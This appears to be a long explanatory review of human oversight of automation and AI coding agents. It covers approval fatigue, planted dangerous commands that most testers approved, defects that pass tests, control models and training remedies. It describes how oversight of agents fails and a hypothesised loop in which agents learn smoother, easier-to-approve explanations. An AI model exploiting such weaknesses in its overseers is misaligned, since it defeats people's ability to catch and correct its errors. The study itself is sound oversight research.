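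The third irony matters most for supervision. People can make up for an unreliable machine by watching it more closely, but only if they notice that they have lost track of what it is doing. The meta-analysis found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness barely correlated with their measured awareness. Among the Tesla drivers, 46% thought the car's automation improved their awareness and 45% reported becoming more complacent. Endsley thinks both can be true, because a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more at some moments and pay less attention at others.

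The evidence for the fifth irony is weaker, because the test measured what ChatGPT wrote, not whether anyone believed it. The first irony is the most dated. The Decoder reports that by early 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. If Endsley is right about the third irony, that progress makes the supervisor's job harder.

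### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

In their account, an agent produces more than a person can follow and asks for approval so often that people approve out of habit. Because the agent does the work, its supervisor gets less practice at looking for evidence and questioning conclusions, and becomes worse at judging its next piece of work. Training could reinforce this. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the next version will produce smoother explanations that are even easier to approve.

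Most of the measurements that Mitchell and colleagues cite come from people who were not supervising agents. Experiments show that people accept wrong suggestions from AI, and one study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The evidence about supervising agents is largely self-report, such as developers saying they feel distant from code they have to review. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users named the erosion of their own understanding of the code as a concern, but this doesn't show that it has happened. The claim that people supervising agents lose situation awareness rests on an analogy with the industrial plants Bainbridge described and with Endsley and Kiris's experiment. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

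They also treat using AI and supervising it as much the same. People may learn little when they let a model write an essay but a lot when they question it closely, as two of Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have done. The studies of doctors' skills also conflict. To test the claim directly, researchers could plant errors in agents' work and see whether the same supervisors catch fewer of them after a year. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so an hour-long laboratory study can't replace such a test.

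Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This explains why adapting may be hard, but it doesn't show that people are failing to adapt.

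They argue that clearer explanations and better logs help but do not solve the problem, because people rarely read explanations in detail, may trust a wrong one, and still get tired.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI, meaning AI that more reliably does what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on users' ratings won't produce them if users prefer confident, agreeable answers. That is a good argument against relying on ratings, but AI doesn't have to be perfect to need less supervision. A large enough drop in errors could outweigh a decline in how well people check for them.

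### Approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a safeguard that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. The person is more likely to miss a malicious action among the five hundred, so asking more often can give less protection. This comparison is a thought experiment, and the paper's results come from modelling, not tests on people.

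The largest test on people is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published it to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so the company had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would do the same if only 3% of requests deserved refusal, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A separate program that automatically checks each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

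| | Program blocked it | Program allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the tester or the program could have stopped each command, together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, about half a percentage point more than the program alone.

Fatigue explains only a small part of why testers approved dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so they were already approving five out of six before they had time to get tired. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

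The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, and this may have made them more careful.

People do push back on other things. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it is about to run a risky command. Supervisors may therefore be more useful for judging whether an agent is doing what they want than for catching risky commands, since they know best what they want. A rejected plan doesn't necessarily contain an error, though, since users also change their minds.

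### Errors that pass review

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes defective in a way that made the checks fail, and sometimes defective but still able to pass them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. When faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the defect, and were often highly confident when they did. Some participants ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

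Some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves a lot of effort and usually works, but it misses any error that the tests don't cover.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise three web tasks at once. Person and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, excluding those that ran out of time or hit technical problems. They did worst on calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, failing ten of twelve attempts. The count doesn't show how many errors people failed to notice, because one participant noticed a mistake but considered it acceptable. Some also had trouble returning to a task they had left running, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the point.

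In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead agent and several others under it. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the lower-ranking agents' errors in three experiments. Agents caught many of the errors themselves, often by reading code and logs, so these percentages don't show how often the person missed errors. The person instead checked whether the results made physical sense.

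People who carefully review an agent's output may still approve its actions without looking closely. Wu and colleagues found that among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. An agent can delete files or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, but only 20% of developers said they logged or audited its actions.

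Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more without close review, but the gap remained. The data are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be reasonable.

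### Complacency or better-targeted checking?

In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible use of limited attention, especially if people who read each request catch as little as the testers did. But automatic approval would also rise if people had simply stopped checking, and the interruptions don't show which explanation is right.

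Two users can interrupt an agent equally often but catch very different numbers of its errors. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 turns go wrong, and that two users each interrupt nine times, a rate of 9%. The first user stops eight of the bad turns. The second stops one, and interrupts eight times because the agent is slow or because they want to do the next step themselves. Actual interruptions also happen for different reasons. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

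The users with 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the product, and they may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. To tell complacency from well-targeted supervision, a company would need to follow the same people over time and know which turns had gone wrong.

The survey gives some support to the less flattering explanation. Developers who gave agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. But the survey did not measure how well they watched the agent while it worked.

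### When should a human take back control?

Yan and colleagues treat this as a mathematical problem. Their starting point is that errors cluster, because an agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then be misled by the result. They represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In its simplest form, the rate at time *t* is

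λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *s*)

Here μ is the normal rate and *s* is the time of a past incident. The sum adds a contribution φ for each past incident, and φ shrinks as time passes. The full model has two kinds of incident, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and each can trigger the other.

In an invented example, incidents normally occur at a rate of 0.1 an hour, and each one raises the rate by 0.4, an effect that halves every hour. The rate is 0.5 just after an incident and falls to 0.15 three hours later if no others occur. Each incident directly causes about 0.58 more on average, and those cause others, so one initial incident leads to about 2.4 in total, including itself. If checking halves the added risk, the total falls to about 1.4. Checking is therefore most useful just after an incident, when the added risk is highest.

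In the model, a controller decides how hard to check and how urgently to hand work between person and AI, while paying for the person's time, for incidents and for each handover. Yan and colleagues trained a program to make these decisions in a simulation. It scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. When the simulation began with the AI in charge, the person's share of the time depended heavily on how strongly incidents triggered each other:

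| Strength of triggering, compared with the standard setting | Time under human control |
|---|---|
| Half | 0.9% |
| Standard | 46.4% |
| One and a half times | 73.6% |

Making the person's time more expensive had the opposite effect, reducing the share of time they were in control from 76.0% at 0.75 times the standard cost to 13.7% at 1.25 times.

There is some evidence that incidents cluster. In records of coding sessions and other agent tasks, past incidents improved predictions of later ones. However, Yan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the test set of coding sessions contained only 52 incidents. The results about control come entirely from the simulation.

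The model assumes that the person is reliable, that checking weakens the chain of errors, and that the controller receives prompt reports of incidents. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the silent defects. If nobody notices an error, the record shows no incident, and the controller becomes more likely to hand control back to the AI. Complacent supervisors also trust the AI more when they notice no errors. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delayed detection would let incidents accumulate and leave the problem for future work.

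The simulated person does not get tired, lose skill or need time to catch up after a handover. The model applies a penalty for each handover, but the person works as well immediately afterwards as an hour later. The model is useful for deciding how to allocate a good supervisor's time, but it assumes most of what out-of-the-loop researchers question.

### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and intervene, override or disregard it. An agent that screened job applicants would be covered, because that use is high-risk, but most coding agents would not. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026),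 an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The power to intervene is the easiest of these to provide, since a company can build in a pause button and give someone the authority to press it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people can also notice anomalies when a failure is visible. The evidence is much less encouraging for plausible errors and long streams of requests, where most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

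Overseers may find it hardest to stay alert to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it, and the developers who knew most about agents' failures didn't check most closely. So a company could tell its overseers about the bias, as the law seems to require, without much change in the errors they catch.

None of these studies tested trained overseers of a high-risk system whose main job was to check it. Such people might do better than a developer trying to finish a program, because they would have fewer competing tasks and more reason to refuse. But they might do worse if the system is nearly always right and their employer expects them to keep up with it.

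## What keeps a supervisor able to intervene?

Warning supervisors about automation bias does little to stop it, but designers and employers have other remedies. Each addresses a particular cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, so a remedy that helps a bored operator may not help one who is busy or out of practice.

### Breaks, alarms and test signals

The simplest remedy for fading attention is to stop watching for a while. In Mackworth's experiment, a half-hour break restored detection completely. Employers can aim for the same effect by rotating people between watching and other work.

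When people take turns on watch, each new person has to catch up. The operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves at least 15 minutes for this before a shift. If catching up takes 15 minutes and people change places every half hour, the person on watch would spend half the time catching up. Overlapping the watches avoids this but takes 45 minutes of paid work for every 30 minutes of watching. Breaks also do little for someone whose mind wanders after a minute or two.

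Bainbridge thought operators need alarms for any rare event they must notice quickly, and perhaps further alarms to show when the first ones have failed. In a large plant, they also need help working out which alarm matters, because too many flashing red lights confuse people.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a fault occurs once every 1,000 hours and the alarm always detects it, but the alarm also sounds falsely once every 100 hours. Ten of every eleven alarms are then false, so the operator has good reason to doubt the next one. A designer can make the alarm less sensitive, but then it may sound too late, as the low-speed alert did on Asiana 214.

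Cameras can check where a person is looking. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, note that several car models already use them to warn inattentive drivers. Bainbridge mentioned a similar proposal from 1981 for a computer to track operators' eyes and check that they were scanning all their instruments. Such a check might have helped the captain of flight 006, who was watching the airspeed too closely. But a camera can't detect whether people understand what they see, as the crashes on Volvo's test track showed.

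Employers can also insert test signals. In airport baggage screening, software sometimes adds a false image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener it was a test. People detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent, so the false images should help screeners find real weapons. Employers can also use them to measure how many threats each screener misses. But screeners may learn to recognise the false images instead of real threats, or stop more harmless bags.

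Bainbridge warned against raising the signal rate by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

False threat images test the screener without making the scanner less reliable, so they largely avoid this objection. They are suitable only where a correct response to the test does no harm. Reporting a false gun delays a screener by a few seconds, but a false fire warning could lead a pilot to shut down a healthy engine and create a real emergency.

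### Letting trainees see the automation fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether seeing failures in training gives people who have stopped checking a reliable machine a reason to start again. They used the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues also used, and analyzed data from 23 engineering students.

All the students heard that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter then told these students how well they had detected the faults. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. It later missed one more.

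| | Only warned | Saw the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Students who missed the second | 22% | 18% |

By the second silent fault, the students who had only been warned were doing almost as well as the others, so they seem to have learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. In a real plant, that first failure could cause damage.

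The training did not affect whether students accepted bad advice. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, in nearly equal numbers from both groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse pattern. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing.

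*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training can't prevent automation bias. Bahner and colleagues' result is a partial exception, because missing a fault when no alarm sounds is one form of that bias. But people seem to learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail, so a trainer would have to show them every important function failing. This is practical for an aid that raises alarms and identifies faults, but much harder for an AI agent, whose possible failures nobody can list. Bahner and colleagues also tested people on the same day they trained them, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit would last a month.

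### Handing the task back for ten minutes

Adaptive automation switches a task between a person and a computer during the work. It may do so on a schedule, when something important happens, or when the person's performance or workload changes. One purpose is to return the task to the person before they stop paying attention to it.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a period of manual control helps people detect automation failures afterwards. They used a flight simulation with the same three tasks as the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, run over three half-hour sessions. Engine monitoring was normally automated, but one group did it manually for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. A control group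 left it automated throughout. Both groups with a manual period detected more automation failures afterwards.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research papers, gives figures for an experiment with the same design and 18 participants. All three groups caught about 35% of the failures in the first 40 minutes. In the ten minutes after the manual period, the two groups that had taken manual control caught about 60%, compared with roughly 30% in the control group. The difference then shrank as the automation continued.

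Experienced pilots also benefited, and a second manual period helped to maintain the improvement. But switching too often may harm performance. In preliminary results from another experiment in the collection, people did worse when control of the steering switched more often, although the effect seemed smaller when they chose when to switch.

The manual period may have helped by refreshing people's skill at monitoring the engines or their picture of the engines' state. It may also just have reminded them to look, as changes in the routine's reliability seemed to do in 1993. Giving another group a ten-minute rest or a different task would help separate these explanations.

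Later experiments did not reproduce the lasting benefit. In Jones (2007), *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, people detected more malfunctions during repeated five-minute manual periods but not afterwards. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, found no significant effect of a manual period among 60 participants. Jones had nine people in each condition and used shorter manual periods, so a modest benefit is still possible.

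*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites seven studies, including the 1996 one, as showing that adaptive automation improves performance and awareness, reduces workload and maintains skills. The results from Jones and from Stader and colleagues make this conclusion look too optimistic, at least for monitoring.

Adaptive automation also adds handovers. Bainbridge cited research by Enstrom and Rouse showing that people must know which tasks the computer is doing and how. Otherwise they have the same problems as a human team without clear roles. A computer that unexpectedly changes its share of the work could therefore cause the kind of mode confusion that contributed to the crash of Asiana 214.

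### Showing what the automation is doing

A supervisor who loses situation awareness while monitoring may need to pay more attention and have better information. Designers can make automation more transparent by showing what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. On Asiana 214, for example, a message such as "no automatic speed control" would have made clear to the crew what HOLD meant.

Bainbridge suggested showing operators each reading's target value alongside its actual value, so they could see any difference. But she recognized that operators won't keep watching the display if the computer almost never fails. And if the computer can work out the target value, it can also compare the two and raise the alarm itself. So this kind of display is probably more useful for diagnosing a problem after an alarm than for detecting it.

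More information also takes longer to read, so people may skip it. It can also be wrong, as it was in the log of the agent that ordered pizza.

A display designed for normal running may hide the first signs of trouble. Bainbridge therefore advised that operators should not have to switch between screens to find out about a fault in another part of the plant. She also endorsed Jervis and Pope's suggestion to show the main readings on dedicated, directly wired instruments and use computer displays only for detail, so that operators would still have the main readings if the computer failed.

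She also worried, more speculatively, that operators might learn less about a process from a display that makes everything obvious, because people remember information better when they have had to think about what it means. Such a display would still help them react quickly, but they might be less prepared for a fault that it doesn't explain.

### Sharing the controls

Designers can also keep people informed by leaving their hands on the controls. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished trading control, in which a person and a computer do the same task at different times, from sharing control, in which they do it at the same time. In haptic shared control, a motor applies a gentle force to the steering wheel, toward the path the computer has calculated. The driver feels this force and can follow it or push against it without switching the system off.

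In a debate written by De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, Abbink argues that drivers should share control with the automation for as long as they are responsible when it fails. He reasons that the force on the wheel lets them feel what the car is about to do, and that steering should keep them in practice. He cites a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed over the steering ran off it.

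De Winter replies that such an untimely failure is rare and that sharing helps little in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers were on average 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with shared control and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which could cancel the safety benefit. Weakening the guidance at high speed prevented this increase. He adds that physical guidance can hinder people from learning a movement, so sharing may not preserve skill as well as Abbink expects. Driver and computer may also push in opposite directions, for instance when only one of them is steering to change lanes, and an annoyed driver may switch the system off.

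De Winter's strongest evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. He supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. From the simulator results, he then estimates the number of crashes in 1,000 emergencies:

| Arrangement | Expected crashes |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
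| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

Shared control does worse than automation alone in emergencies because the outcome still depends on what the driver does, even when the computer is right. De Winter says automation alone would have fewer crashes even if it steered wrongly in a quarter of emergencies.

But these are emergencies, in which a person can add little. Abbink accepts automatic braking in the last second before a collision, but argues for sharing control during the long stretches when a driver could still notice and correct a mistake, and De Winter's calculation doesn't cover those stretches.

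In judging the debate over whether drivers and automation should trade or share control, Petermeijer prefers trading where conditions are simple and the car can warn the driver well in advance. He prefers sharing where conditions are less predictable and the system's limits are unclear, and manual driving where conditions are too complex for either.

This division is reasonable, but de Winter and colleagues call it hypothetical, and most of their evidence comes from simulators. Petermeijer also points out that drivers could keep their hands on the wheel while their minds wander. On Volvo's test track, drivers who had to hold the wheel responded no better than those who didn't. This supports his doubt, although these drivers were not sharing control in Abbink's sense.

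### Keeping skills in use

Practice is the obvious remedy for a fading skill. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions are suitable. The long-haul captains tested by Haslbeck and colleagues flew less accurate approaches, which suggests that such practice is useful. But flying by hand is less precise and gives the crew more work, so pilots will mostly practise on quiet flights, in conditions very unlike those in which they would need the skill.

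Hand flying exercises only some of the skills that fade. The 747 pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had far more trouble with navigation than with hand flying, and a pilot who hand-flies a route the computer still displays gets little practice at working out where the aircraft is. Pilots therefore also need to practice planning a descent without a glideslope and diagnosing misleading instruments.

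De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment by Ammons and others in which people learned to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead. When they tried again one to two years later, they were worse for the first 15 minutes than at the end of training. People may relearn such a skill fairly quickly, but the crew of flight 447 had less than five minutes.

Simulators let people practise failures that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant or aircraft. Bainbridge thought that a very crude simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. People can learn from pictures of a control panel to recognise a fault that shows up in a steady set of readings. If the fault shows only in how the readings change, they need a simulation that runs over time.

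A trainee who already knows which fault is coming gets little practice at diagnosis. Trainers should therefore use rare faults without telling the trainee which one to expect.

### How fast is the failure?

None of these remedies helps if the failure is over before a person can respond. Bainbridge therefore based the choice of response on how fast the failure happens and how easily the process can be stopped.

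| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Automatic shutdown |
| Failure takes a few seconds, without warning | Reliable automatic response |
| Failure is somewhat slower | Rehearsed action that gains time |
| The process can be left for several minutes | Operator works out what is wrong and acts |
| No response is adequate and failure would be unacceptable | Do not build the system |

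Her example of a very fast failure is a fault in a pressurised water reactor. If nothing beforehand had shown that the fault was coming, even an operator who had been following the plant perfectly would be no help, so the reactor needs an automatic response, whatever it costs. The plant also needs its operators, because the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and they have to make sure that it stays cool. They may have minutes or hours for this, which makes good displays and practice at diagnosis worthwhile.

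An aircraft in cruise can't stop, so the crew or the automation has to keep it stable. When flight 447 lost its airspeed readings, the pilots needed a rehearsed action, such as holding pitch and thrust at their normal cruise settings, to give them time to diagnose the problem. The BEA's simulation suggests that this would have worked.

Bainbridge argues that a system can rely on rehearsed actions only if operators practice often in a realistic simulator and designers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every type. If a failure requires more actions than a person can complete in time, the computer has to do some of them. The recorded training of the pilot flying on flight 447 fell well short of these conditions.

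The failure on Flight 006 developed more slowly, so the crew had several minutes to diagnose it. They would have benefited most from a warning that the autopilot was turning the control wheel unusually far. Bainbridge recommended this kind of warning for automatic systems that can hide a fault by compensating for it.

In a batch process, such as making a chemical in a heated vessel, the correct readings change as the batch proceeds. Suppose the temperature should rise from 20°C to 80°C in an hour, or 1°C a minute, but a fault makes it rise by 2°C a minute. An alarm set at 85°C would sound after 32.5 minutes. An alarm set at 5°C above the current target would sound after 5 minutes, giving the operator an extra 27.5 minutes to intervene.

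If turning off the heater makes a reaction vessel safe and spoils only one batch, the computer can do it without waiting for the operator. But some reactions produce their own heat and continue after the heater is off. The vessel needs automatic cooling if the temperature can rise within seconds, while an operator may have time to find the cause of a slower rise. If the reaction could produce heat faster than any available cooling can remove it and burst the vessel, and the harm would be unacceptable, Bainbridge's rule is not to build the plant.
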